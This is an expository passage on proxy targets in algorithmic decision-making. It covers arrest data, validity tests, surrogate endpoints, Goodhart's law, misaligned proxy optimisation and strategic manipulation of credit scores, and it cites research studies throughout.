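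In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender. The gap was wide for robbery (36% against 19%) and aggravated assault (62% against 44%), but much narrower for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

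Most of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89% of offenders in simple assaults were black, police made arrests in 26% of cases. In the Nashville area, where 57% were black, they made arrests in 54%. Within each place, black and white offenders faced similar arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the low rates in places with more black offenders, though the data are not enough to tell which is right: police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

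Suppose 30% of the defendants in each group will commit another violent crime, and police arrest 56% of the white reoffenders and 42% of the black ones. The rearrest rates will be 16.8% and 12.6%, so a model that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate white defendants as more dangerous on average.

This is the reverse of what many critics of these tools expect. But for drug and traffic offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A tool that predicts arrest for any crime therefore combines errors in opposite directions, and nobody can tell which is larger from arrest data alone. Errors can also affect groups that aren't defined by race. Because most reported rapes do not lead to an arrest, a model trained on arrests may severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders.

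The study covers only crimes that police knew about, and its 16 states may not represent the rest of the country. When the researchers adjusted for the details of each crime, the remaining effect of an offender's race was small for assault, and its direction depended on which set of crimes they examined. The large differences between places and types of crime are a stronger reason than the overall racial gap to doubt arrest as a measure of offending.

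### When an extra input makes decisions worse

When a model is trained to predict a biased proxy, an extra input can improve its predictions of the proxy while making its predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often give a model all the data they have, but with such a target they can't assume that useful information will improve the predictions and the rest will have no effect.

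Their main example is a defendant's neighbourhood. Two defendants may have the same number of past arrests, though one lives in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed one. The first has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, the first defendant is also less likely to reoffend, but more likely to be arrested if they do.

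Suppose that, among people with the same arrest record, half live in a heavily policed area and half in a lightly policed one. In the heavily policed area, 40% will reoffend and police will catch 60% of them, so the rearrest rate is 24%. In the lightly policed area, 50% will reoffend and police will catch 30% of them, so the rate is 15%. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict rearrest will rank everyone from the heavily policed area as riskier. If a judge has to detain half of these people and follows that ranking, 40% of those detained would have reoffended, compared with 45% if the judge had chosen at random.

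The theorem measures error as the average squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome. When a developer adds an input, this error changes by

V − 2C

Both terms compare people who are alike on all the other inputs. V is how much the new input makes their predictions vary, and is never negative. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. It is positive if people with higher predictions have higher true outcomes.

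If the proxy is the true outcome plus random noise, C equals V and the error falls by V, so the usual advice that more information is better holds. If C is zero or negative, any input that changes the predictions makes them worse. Adding an input reduces the error only if C is more than half of V. If the input has a straight-line effect on the predictions, adding it helps only if its effect on the true outcome is in the same direction as its effect on the proxy and more than half as large. In the invented example, living in the heavily policed area raises the chance of rearrest by 9 percentage points but lowers the chance of reoffending by 10.

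Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give developers a simpler rule, which is to drop an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. This often happens when an input has little to do with the true outcome but affects how the outcome gets recorded. They cite a study of Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested a larger share of the black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did.

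Fogliato and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern may be reversed for violent crime, since arrests were rarer in places with more black offenders. The condition could still hold. Where police solve few crimes, a given arrest record implies more offending, but another arrest is less likely. Both correlations change sign, so they still have opposite signs.

The researchers tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model used age, past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area, and the other left out the area. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so the researchers simulated the true outcomes under a range of assumptions. The model without the area did better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, but the model with the area did better when they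 assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest records cannot show which assumption is correct.

Health care offers a firmer test because the researchers had a direct measure of illness. They used the synthetic version of the health-cost data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted future costs. The larger used 150 inputs, while the smaller used 128 and left out past costs and demographic details such as race. For each model, they counted the selected patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these high-need patients however many places the programme had, and it also selected more black patients.

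Knowing a patient's race improved the diabetes estimates when the target included blood tests, but here leaving out both race and past costs gave better results because the target was different. Among equally ill patients, race and past bills mostly indicate who gets care easily, which helps predict spending but not illness.

Developers can calculate an input's correlation with the proxy from their own records, but they need at least some data on the true outcome to find the input's correlation with that. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a smaller group when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. That group may be too small to train a model but large enough to compare one set of inputs with another. When nobody can measure the true outcome, as with undetected crime, developers can simulate it under a range of plausible assumptions and see whether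 the choice of inputs changes.

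## How to test whether a proxy measures what it should

When nobody can measure the true outcome, even for a small group, developers must judge a proxy from indirect evidence. Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence and depression, so they assess *construct validity*, the degree to which a variable measures the concept it is meant to represent. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied psychologists' checks for construct validity to automated decisions. They treat validity as a matter of degree, and a proxy can do well on one check and badly on another.

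### Checks borrowed from psychology

The lender's target variable, whether a borrower falls 90 days behind on payments within 24 months, can serve as a test case. It is meant to measure creditworthiness, which the lender defined as the ability to repay the loan on the agreed terms.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a variable covers the whole construct and nothing else. The lender has already noted that its target misses late defaults and counts people who catch up as defaulters. The target also partly measures the lender's own terms, because someone might repay a loan at 10% interest but default on the same loan at 25%. The lender can find most of these problems without data, by asking lending experts.

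*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct. The lender could check whether the same borrowers repaid other lenders, or whether they had paid off the loan in full by year five. A credit score would be a poor comparison, because it is itself based largely on missed payments. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar warning about COMPAS, which would probably agree with any other tool that treats arrests as crimes. Disagreement can be more informative, as in their example of Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who got a low score from a model based on pupils' test results despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.

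A variable has *discriminant validity* if it does not accidentally measure something else. Default might partly measure whether a borrower has rich parents who can cover a missed payment, or whether a large local employer has closed. Some correlation is legitimate, though. Income affects whether people can repay, and it differs between racial groups, so even a perfect measure of creditworthiness would correlate with race. This makes it hard to decide how much correlation is too much.

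*Predictive validity* means that a variable predicts other things that ought to follow from the construct. For example, people who default within 24 months should be more likely to go bankrupt later. But the lender should be careful with this evidence, because a default makes later borrowing more expensive and so could help cause the bankruptcy. Predictive validity differs from the usual accuracy test, in which developers check a model's predictions against new cases of the same target.

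The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool used a check of this kind, according to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They found that the tool's foster care scores also picked out children who later went to hospital with injuries. This is useful evidence because hospitals, not the child welfare agency, record the injuries.

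A measure should also be reliable, giving similar results when nothing important has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a model that scored Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. To test for this, the lender could move its window to 23 or 25 months and count how many borrowers change category.

All these checks can mislead if the lender runs them only on people who got loans. *A Validity Perspective* cites a lending study in which the gaps between groups in a model's predictions looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. The lender has application details for the people it refused, and can use them to estimate results for all applicants. These estimates are sound only if the details include everything that affected both approval and repayment.

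### A test for predicting the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a statistical test for discriminant validity that resembles a placebo trial. If people who take a sugar pill recover as well as those who take the drug, researchers doubt that the drug works. Similarly, if a score for academic success predicts race as well as it predicts grades, there is reason to doubt that it measures academic success.

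The test has five steps.

1. The developer chooses one or more *permissible proxies*, recorded outcomes that reasonably stand in for the construct, and an *impermissible proxy*, something the score should not be predicting. All of them must be yes-or-no variables.
2. Using data set aside for this purpose, the developer converts the score into a separate calibrated forecast of each variable. A law school's score would become one forecast of good grades and another of race.
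3. On new cases, the developer calculates the *loss* for each forecast, which is a measure of how wrong it was.
4. With one permissible proxy, the developer subtracts each person's loss on it from their loss on the impermissible proxy, and tests whether the differences tend to be above zero. With several, the developer ranks each person's losses and checks whether the impermissible proxy tends to have a higher loss than chance would explain.
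5. If the result would be unlikely for a score that predicts the impermissible proxy just as well, the score passes, and Coston calls it "discriminant". Otherwise the verdict is "indiscriminant".

A pass is evidence that the score predicts the permissible proxies better, and the test limits the chance of a false pass, usually to 5%. An "indiscriminant" verdict is inconclusive, since the score may be predicting the wrong thing or there may be too few cases to tell. Coston advises developers to collect more data and then reconsider the target, and warns against adjusting the model until it passes. Testing several models or traits requires a stricter cutoff, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

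A small example shows both the arithmetic and a weakness. Suppose a lender's score divides past borrowers into two halves, and 10% of the low-risk half and 30% of the high-risk half defaulted. Those percentages are the calibrated forecasts. If the loss is the squared error, a calibrated forecast of p has an average loss of p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for the low-risk half, 0.21 for the high-risk half and 0.15 overall. The table compares default with two traits that the score should not predict.

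| Variable | Low-risk half | High-risk half | Average loss | Loss if the forecast ignores the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10% | 30% | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Being a woman | 25% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| Belonging to a small minority | 5% | 5% | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With enough borrowers, this score passes the test for sex, even though three-quarters of the people it rates as high-risk are women. The score contains no information about who belongs to the minority, but it fails the test for that trait. This is because a rare trait is easy to forecast, since guessing "no" for everyone is nearly always right. Coston calibrates each forecast partly to keep differences in how common the variables are from distorting the comparison. Calibration corrects forecasts that are too high or too low, but it does not make a rare trait harder to guess. A better comparison is how much the score improves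 each forecast. It reduces the loss by 6% for default, 25% for sex and 0% for the minority.

### Law school and COMPAS results

Coston first applied the test to a model that used applicants' college grades and law school admission test scores to predict whether their first-year law school grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam.

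The model passed for gender, which was the hardest of the four variables to predict for 46% of people and the easiest for 2%. It failed for race, which was the easiest to predict for 91%. A version trained to hide race also failed for race.

The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks. Because 93% of the people in the dataset are white, even a score with no information about race would probably fail the test. Coston's result for family income supports this. The model could barely pick out applicants from the richest families (AUC 0.54), but it failed the test for income too, because only about 8% of applicants were in the top income category.

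AUC does not depend on how common a trait is, and it gives a better reason to worry about the original model. That model's AUC was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for passing the bar. In the version trained to hide race, the AUC for race fell to 0.64, about the same as that version's AUC for passing the bar. The test produced the same result for both models despite this large difference.

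Coston also tested COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with rearrest within two years as the permissible proxy. Earlier research had found that simple models using only age and past offences do about as well as more complex ones, so Coston examined whether COMPAS does more than pick out young people. COMPAS failed the test for being under 25. It also narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a cutoff of 0.025, though some of the supplementary results list it as a pass. The AUCs were close, at 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being black.

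Even clearly passing the test would not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime rather than arrest. The data also exclude defendants whom judges kept in jail, even though courts also use COMPAS to assess them. Coston chose rearrest only to illustrate the method and does not recommend building models on it.

### Tracing how the proxy was produced

These checks may show that a proxy is wrong but not why. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a causal framework for finding the reason. Developers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, linking the model's inputs, information that people saw but the model did not, past decisions, the construct and the proxy. The diagram can represent five sources of error.

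| Source of error | What happens | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the construct | Defaults after month 24 do not count |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | A large loan makes it harder for the borrower to keep up |
| Selective labels | Records show the outcome of only one decision | Refused applicants have no repayment record |
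| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured certain kinds of people | Few borrowers in the data have irregular incomes |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | Loan officers approved people with irregular incomes if they had large savings |

Measurement error can affect any system, but the other four arise only when the decision influences the outcome, as in lending. They don't arise when a model estimates the nutrients in a meal, for example, because the estimate doesn't change the food.

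Guerdan and colleagues also divide the work into a measurement model, which links the construct to recorded data, and a prediction model, which links the inputs to that measurement. The lender's measurement model is just the assumption that people who default within 24 months are the ones who were not creditworthy. Developers often leave such assumptions unstated. They can test the prediction model on new cases, but not the measurement model, because no dataset contains the construct.

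Developers can train a model on one proxy and test how well it predicts other proxies. They can also use the Oracle Test, a thought experiment devised by Chouldechova and colleagues. For example, a lender might imagine a machine that perfectly predicts default within 24 months, then list any concerns that would remain. These concerns, such as borrowers repaying by skipping meals, usually relate to the target rather than the model.

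An auditor can draw different conclusions from a proxy depending on whether it is an effect of the true outcome, as default is of poor creditworthiness, or a cause of it, as high blood pressure is of strokes. Mhasawade and colleagues worked out how this affects a test of whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. Suppose the link between proxy and true outcome is the same in every group. If the proxy is an effect, a gap between groups in the proxy implies a gap in the true outcome, but random error in the proxy can hide a real gap. If the proxy is a cause, equal results on the proxy imply equal results on the true outcome, but a gap in the proxy doesn't show whether the true outcome differs without further assumptions.

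### How much error a fairness verdict can withstand

Developers who cannot remove the errors in a proxy can still use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how much those errors matter. The earlier example of two groups of 100 loan applicants shows how it works. The lender refused 18 of the 81 would-be repayers in group A (22%) and 30 of the 75 in group B (40%), a gap of 18 percentage points.

Suppose that up to five people in each group have the wrong recorded outcome. If five refused applicants in group A who were recorded as defaulters would have repaid, the rate there is 23/86, or 27%. If five refused applicants in group B who were recorded as repayers would have defaulted, the rate there is 25/70, or 36%. The gap would then be 9 points, or 27 points if the errors went the other way. With ten errors in each group, the gap could disappear, since 28/91 and 20/65 are equal. The approval rates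 remain 70% and 50% in all these cases.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this calculation. The user draws a causal diagram of what is wrong with the data and sets a limit on the size of the error, such as the share of people whose proxy differs from the true outcome. The software finds the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit both the data and the limit. By raising the limit step by step, the user can find how much error makes the fairness result uninformative.

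The software covers errors in the proxy, people missing from the data, and other policies of the organisation that affect the outcome. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves loans with one model and sets interest rates with another. If the bank charges one group higher interest, that group will default more often, and a model trained on the results may then seem justified in refusing loans to its members. Every benchmark dataset the researchers examined had at least one of these three problems, and about 60% had all three.

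Tests on 14 datasets showed that small errors in the data could make many fairness results meaningless. One model, trained on a standard income dataset, was designed to have equal error rates in both groups. If up to 5% of the outcomes were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the true gap in error rates could be anything up to the maximum possible. Comparisons of approval rates were the most robust, and comparisons of how often a model's positive predictions are correct in each group were the least robust.

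These are worst cases, and real errors rarely fall where they would do the most damage. Extra assumptions narrow the range, but a false assumption can make a fragile result look solid. For COMPAS, Fawkes and colleagues tried assuming that everyone with a recorded new offence committed it, so that all the errors are undetected crimes. They also tried the opposite assumption, that all the errors are false convictions, and got different ranges. They advise starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that users can see which ones the result depends on.

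### Lessons from medical trials

Medical researchers have a well-developed theory of proxies because trials that wait for patients to die or have a stroke are slow and expensive. Researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure, which stands in for the outcome patients care about.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate should provide a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome. The central condition is

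P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. In words, once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the outcome. The treatment's whole effect must therefore show up in the surrogate.

Few surrogates are likely to meet this standard, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls very high and probably unrealistic. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* points out that a surrogate can also meet it for one treatment but not for another. Even when a surrogate meets the standard, the treatment may not work through it, because something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome.

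A heart drug trial called CAST showed that improving a proxy can worsen the outcome it stands for. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. The trial gave one of these drugs to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. Researchers stopped it after following patients for an average of ten months because those on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

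Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate, or proxy, and people with better surrogate results do better on average, but the treatment still does harm. Suppose patients with extra heartbeats have a 10% risk of dying within a year, and patients without them have a 4% risk. A drug that stops the extra beats in 80% of patients should reduce the average risk from 10% to 5.2%. But if the drug also adds 6 percentage points to everyone's risk in some other way, the average risk rises to 11.2%, and doctors who look only at heartbeats will wrongly conclude that the drug helps.

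The same thing could happen to the lender. Among ordinary loans, people who default within 24 months are less likely to repay in full. If the lender lets everyone pay only interest for the first two years, early defaults will probably fall. But payments will jump after that, and more people may default in the end. A proxy that works well for comparing borrowers can therefore be useless for judging a change in policy.

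Medical statisticians now test proxies, which they call surrogates, directly. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe methods that combine many trials to test whether patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that surrogates usually do well on the first test but less often on the second. A lender could run the second test if it had changed its loan terms several times and followed the borrowers to the end of their loans.

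Newer methods estimate the risk of the surrogate paradox when a new study measures only the surrogate. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) uses one earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) uses several. Both methods allow the relationship between the surrogate and the true outcome to differ in the new study, but researchers still have to decide how large a difference is plausible.

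### What no test can settle

Some proxies can eventually be checked against the outcome they stand for. Medical researchers can count deaths, for example, and a lender can see who repaid a five-year loan. But nobody can know whether a refused applicant would have repaid, or how many crimes never came to light.

Different rates of reoffending can produce the same arrest records. Suppose police rearrest 24% of released defendants. Perhaps 40% reoffended and police caught 60% of them, or perhaps 80% reoffended and police caught 30%. Arrest records alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. A survey of crime victims might help, but only if its errors differ from those in the arrest records.

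The formal methods have this problem too. Coston's test works only if the permissible proxies reflect the construct better than the impermissible one does, and nobody can verify that without observing the construct. Sensitivity analysis can show that errors in 10% of the records would change the conclusion, but not whether the records contain that many errors.

People may also disagree about the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over how to measure fairness are often disputes about values, and that the mathematics makes these disputes harder for the people affected to follow. With creditworthiness, one manager may think it means being able to repay out of one's own income, while another would also count reliable help from a parent. They would disagree about which borrowers were creditworthy even if they had a record of every payment and its source.

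## How optimising a proxy harms goals it leaves out

A proxy can pass every test on past data and still fail once a system starts to optimise it, because those data show how the proxy and the goal moved together when nobody was trying to raise the proxy. An optimising system selects the cases where the proxy is highest or changes something to raise it, and either can create conditions unlike those in which the data were collected.

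The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

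### Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

Goodhart's law does not explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can cause this and often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so anyone who picks the highest values of the proxy also picks lucky errors. Suppose a shop tries 20 prices for a week each and keeps the one that made the most profit. That price is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky week. If luck varies as much as the true profitability of the prices does, a price that beat the average by 200 in its test week will beat it by only about 100 from then on. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone,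 and treats this variant as the easiest to beat because a forecaster can allow for it in advance. The shop, for instance, can plan for 100 instead of 200.

The *extremal* variant occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose the shop buys an item for $6 and sells 100 a week at $10. Trials between $9 and $11 show that each extra dollar loses five sales. A pricing program that assumes this trend continues will recommend $18, where it predicts 60 sales and a weekly profit of $720 instead of $400. But if a rival sells the same item for $15, hardly anyone will pay $18. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. The prediction can also fail without such a change, if the relationship between price and sales was always more complicated than the straight line that fitted the trials.

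In the *causal* variant, the decision-maker's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Borrowers who pay by automatic transfer might default less, mainly because organised people choose to pay that way. If the lender makes automatic transfers compulsory, disorganised borrowers will pay that way too, but they will still run out of money. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats while raising the death rate are a medical example of the same problem.

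The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A driver who registers a car at a cousin's address to get cheaper insurance does something similar. As more drivers do this, a registered address becomes a worse indicator of where a car is usually parked.

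### When the proxy covers only part of the goal

A proxy can also measure one part of the goal perfectly and omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case with a mathematical model of a designer and a system that acts for the designer. The designer cares about L attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only J of them (J < L). The model makes four main assumptions.

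1. The designer's utility, U, rises with every attribute and changes without jumps.
2. All the attributes draw on shared resources. Once these run out, more of one attribute means less of another.
3. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
4. The system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower one of these attributes a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the earlier state could not have been final.

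A state with some attributes at their floor can still be acceptable, and the main theorem gives the condition under which it is bad. Under that condition, for any such proxy and any level of utility u, however low, full optimisation of the proxy leaves the designer with u or less if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition, which is both necessary and sufficient, is that for every u the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which in this setting means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable.

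The proof again relies on moving resources. The set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, if an omitted attribute's floor is low enough, the system can move resources from that attribute to one in the proxy. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. A system that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the set's highest proxy value, and the designer's utility will then be below u.

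Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition. Suppose a lender cares about both its own income from a borrower, a, and the money the borrower has left to live on, b. There are 10 units to divide, so a + b = 10, and the lender's full goal is

U = ln a + ln b

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as the amount grows. The system's objective is just a.

| a (in the proxy) | b (omitted) | U |
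|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |

Moving a small amount from b to a changes U at a rate of 1/a − 1/b, which is positive until a reaches 5 and negative afterwards. If a was between 1 and 5 in all the lender's past loans, the goal rose with the proxy, though by smaller amounts as a approached 5. The proxy would therefore look excellent, but a system that optimised it fully would leave the lender worse off than when it started.

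The final value of U depends on how low b can fall. U ends at about 0 if b's minimum is 0.1 and at −2.3 if it is 0.01, and each further tenfold drop in the minimum lowers U by another 2.3.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but their objective includes only two of these. In their simulation, optimising revenue and engagement raised total utility at first and then reduced it below its starting level. The same eventually happened with every other pair.

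The model does not show how soon the harm begins. Competitors, laws or a shortage of customers often stop real systems well short of the maximum. The model also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with those in the proxy, but a lender that made its application form easier to read might both gain customers and help them.

### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values its own attributes as the designer does. Suppose a is 1 and b is 5, with 4 units unused. Holding b at 5 lets the system raise a to 5, which increases U from 1.6 to 3.2. But if a is 1 and b is 9, no units are left, so the system cannot raise a, even though a better division exists. The bigger difficulty in practice is that the designer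 would have to stop the system from affecting many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to update the proxy repeatedly. At regular intervals, the designer checks the state of the world and keeps the objective, replaces it or turns the system off. Updating is not guaranteed to help if the system can waste resources, because it might destroy a lot of b for a tiny gain in a before anyone intervenes. The researchers therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces an omitted attribute only to increase one in the proxy. Under that assumption, the designer should choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is how much utility changes for each unit of resources spent on them. In the loan example, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. When a is 1 and b is 9, the objective should be a. When a is 8 and b is 2, it should be b. When both are 5, the designer should turn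 the system off.

Each proxy is safe only near the state the designer chose it for, so the system must change the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two remedies lets the system converge on the best possible state if it trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, holds everything else fixed, and gets a new pair at each step.

Both remedies require designers to know what is happening to attributes outside the proxy. Designers often leave an attribute out because it is hard to measure, so this requirement is difficult to meet. If they can measure the attribute, they can add it to the objective instead of using either remedy.

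### Judges with more than one goal

Human decision-makers often know about goals that the developers left out, which makes it hard to compare their decisions with an algorithm's. A person may do worse on the measured outcome because they were also pursuing other goals. Researchers call this *omitted payoffs bias*. As Guerdan and colleagues note, some also use the term for measurement problems. Better data on the same outcome would not fix the bias when it arises because the person cares about more than the predicted risk.

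Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants before trial. The first has a 20% chance of missing court and will lose a job if detained. The second has a 15% chance of missing court and has no job. An algorithm that predicts missed court dates would release the second. But if a missed court date does 100 units of harm to society and a lost job does 30, the expected harm is 20 if the judge releases the first defendant and 15 + 30 = 45 if the judge releases the second, because the first then loses the job. Releasing the first is therefore the better decision, even though it makes the judge look worse on missed court dates.

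*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and coauthors, studies bail decisions in New York City. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that cases are assigned almost at random to judges, some of whom are more lenient than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose which of them to detain until its overall detention rate matched that of a stricter judge. They then compared the two crime rates.

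These results alone could not show that the algorithm was better, because judges might have accepted more missed court dates to prevent violence or to treat racial groups more equally. When the researchers checked these outcomes, they found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime, and that it could achieve its gains while narrowing racial disparities. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the gains also remained when the researchers assumed judges might care about defendants' jobs or marriages.

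The review also describes a model that Kleinberg's team trained to imitate the judges, which reduced crime more than the judges did. If the judges had been consistently sacrificing some safety for another goal, a model that copied them should have made much of the same sacrifice. Its success suggests that the judges did worse partly because they were inconsistent. But a researcher can test only for goals that leave a trace in the data. If a judge released someone because their child was ill, and the file did not mention the child, the decision would still look like a mistake. *Man and machine* mentions another study of the same data, which found that the effect of replacing every judge's decision with the algorithm's depended on assumptions about what policymakers want.

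### Applicants who adapt to the score

Unlike defendants, who cannot change their past arrests, loan applicants can change some of the facts a lender uses. In Kenya, many apps offer small loans based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of adults there had such a "digital credit" loan outstanding when Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran the experiment reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app paid cash rewards because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans.

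In some weeks, the app recorded participants' normal phone use without paying them to change it. In other weeks, it offered randomly chosen participants money for doing more of one thing, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. An extra US cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

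The researchers used these results to predict how people would respond to a scoring rule. Suppose a rule pays w for each unit of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour by d units costs a person cd²/2 in effort, where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. The person gains

wd − cd²/2

which is highest when d = w/c. A standard model for predicting income put a weight of −0.395 cents on each outgoing text, because people with higher incomes sent fewer. With the estimated c of 0.035, a typical person who knew the rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The same model paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, but c was 0.591 for calls, so the person would make only about one more.

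A standard model uses the weights that best fit normal behaviour. The researchers' "strategy-robust" model uses the weights that should predict best after people have responded to them. It cut the weight on outgoing texts to −0.107 but kept most of the weight on calls.

In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. It used the standard or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or showed it with a calculator. The table shows the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) across rules for income, intelligence and phone activity. The average reward was about $3.

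| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal phone use, no reward | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error only 8% higher than the standard rule kept secret, which suggests that lenders could explain their scores with a fairly small loss of accuracy. The experiment gives good evidence that people respond to payments for simple behaviours such as texting. Participants who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone tended to change their calls and texts in the wrong direction. The evidence for the robust rule is weaker, because the comparison of disclosed rules covers only 468 weekly observations and phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

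Lenders more often keep their rules secret and retrain the model from time to time. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach with figures chosen to show how badly it can go. The standard rule's average squared error was 0.27 before people responded to the rule and 3,961 afterwards. Retraining reduced the error to 626 and then to 8.4, but it took about 1,000 rounds to approach the robust rule's 1.9. When the model learned only from the latest round, it alternated indefinitely between giving a behaviour a high weight, which led people to fake it, and a low weight, which led them to stop.

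People also differ in how well they can game a rule. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that gaming was 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile of this ability than for someone at the 10th. A lender that scores phone use may therefore favour applicants who are good at changing their scores over those who are likely to repay.

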